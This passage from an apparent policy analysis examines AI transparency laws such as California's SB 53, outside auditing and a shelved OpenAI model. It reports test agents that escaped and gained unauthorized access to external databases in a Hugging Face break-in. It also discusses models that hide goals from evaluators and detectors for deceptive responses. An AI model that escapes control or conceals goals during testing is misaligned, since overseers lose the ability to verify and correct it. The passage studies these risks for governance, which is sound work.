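New York's and Illinois's frontier laws weren't in force yet. As far as the public record shows, no law required OpenAI to tell the public that the model existed or that it had failed the tests. The ban on misleading statements would apply to anything OpenAI said about the model's catastrophic risk, but OpenAI could comply by saying nothing.

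Tying disclosure to release also makes the published record look better than the full results. Suppose a developer tests ten models, shelves two that do badly and releases the other eight. Its transparency reports would cover only the eight models it considered safe enough to release. The unpublished results for the other two might be the best evidence about whether newer training methods are making models harder to control.

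There are reasonable arguments against publishing everything about a shelved model. The model poses little direct risk to customers, and its developer might test less thoroughly if every failure made the news. The developer could also improve the model and release it later, as often happens with ordinary software. These arguments are weaker if the developer's employees still use the model internally, which is why Charnock and colleagues propose regular disclosures that don't depend on release.

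GPT-6.1 Astra is also the case in which a company's safety procedures seem to have worked best. OpenAI gave up a planned launch, and it has since said that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. OpenAI's published framework may have helped prevent harm if it was the source of the standards that Astra failed, but the public documents deserve little credit if those were separate internal standards. It isn't clear from the press coverage which is true. No outside evaluators appear to have published findings on the model, so the closest thing to an external check came from reporters, who relied mostly on what the company and its staff told them.

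### Limits of the three cases

These cases can't show how often disclosure works. All three became public, so they exclude incidents that companies kept secret. They also exclude most successes, because an attack that a customer prevented after reading a system card usually goes unreported. Both developers publish more than many competitors, and a company like xAI might have provided much less to examine.

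Consumer forms did poorly partly because the cases chosen were frontier incidents. If the cases had involved copied books or a child's dependence on a companion chatbot, a safety framework would have looked just as irrelevant. The cases also don't show that template reuse made anything worse. Even if California had designed its transparency report from scratch, a report required only at release would still have missed both the escaped test agents and the shelved model.

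Although the Hugging Face break-in is only one case, it means it's no longer plausible that the state will learn of every serious loss of control through SB 53's incident rules.

### The case for verification

The most detailed defense of SB 53's approach is *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues. They would trust companies to design their own safety practices because companies have much of the relevant expertise. Public bodies would verify the evidence.

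The report came out after the break-in and acknowledges that models have gained unauthorized access to external databases. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs stronger evaluators and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also think early decisions about how detailed frameworks should be and how officials sort through incident reports will affect the state's approach for years.

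The three cases support the "verify" half of this argument more than they support SB 53 as it stands. METR learned things about OpenAI and Anthropic that readers couldn't have learned from the companies' published documents, but it did so because the companies gave it access. The companies also set important limits on what METR could examine or publish, and SB 53 gives independent evaluators no right to inspect a model.

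Several of the contributors now have a stake in how California implements the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, works at OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined the California office that receives the incident reports. They did the work before moving, and people with relevant expertise often end up in such jobs.

#### What auditors can't see from tests

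Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that SB 53 kept SB 1047's concern with catastrophic risk but dropped its means of verification. They also argue that even good outside testing can't establish some of the most important safety claims.

Testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but passing a test can't prove that the model has no hidden goal. A model that conceals such a goal whenever it might be under evaluation could behave perfectly in every test, and an auditor couldn't use the scores to distinguish it from an equally well-behaved model without one.

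Seth and Sankarapu want auditors to examine models' internal workings as well. They cite research in which simple detectors, trained on a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1%. Auditors would need access to the model's weights and activity, which independent evaluators rarely get. Even with that access, if ten responses in 10,000 were deceptive, such a detector would raise about 100 false alarms and about ten real ones, and someone would still have to investigate them.

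They probably read too much into SB 53, which requires summaries of risk assessments but not proof that a developer's models have no hidden goals. Their argument also matters less for claims that can be checked against existing evidence. METR could assess Anthropic's research speed from benchmarks, staffing and computing records, and the Hugging Face investigation could reconstruct actions that had already occurred. It would be much harder for an auditor to certify that a new model will never try something similar.

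#### Auditors under the White House accord

Some outside checks will soon be more routine. On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

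Companies are supposed to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, so early contracts may have to allow for requirements that don't exist yet. The commitments are voluntary, unlike the outside-audit requirement in Illinois.

In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), Wiener and the sponsors of New York's and Illinois's AI safety laws call for an independently verified agreement to pace development until safety research catches up. OpenAI has backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

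The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic placed on METR suggest that an auditor's contract will matter more than its title. If the new auditors can't choose which incidents to examine, or can't disclose that a company limited their work, a clean audit could reassure the public without answering the questions these incidents raised.
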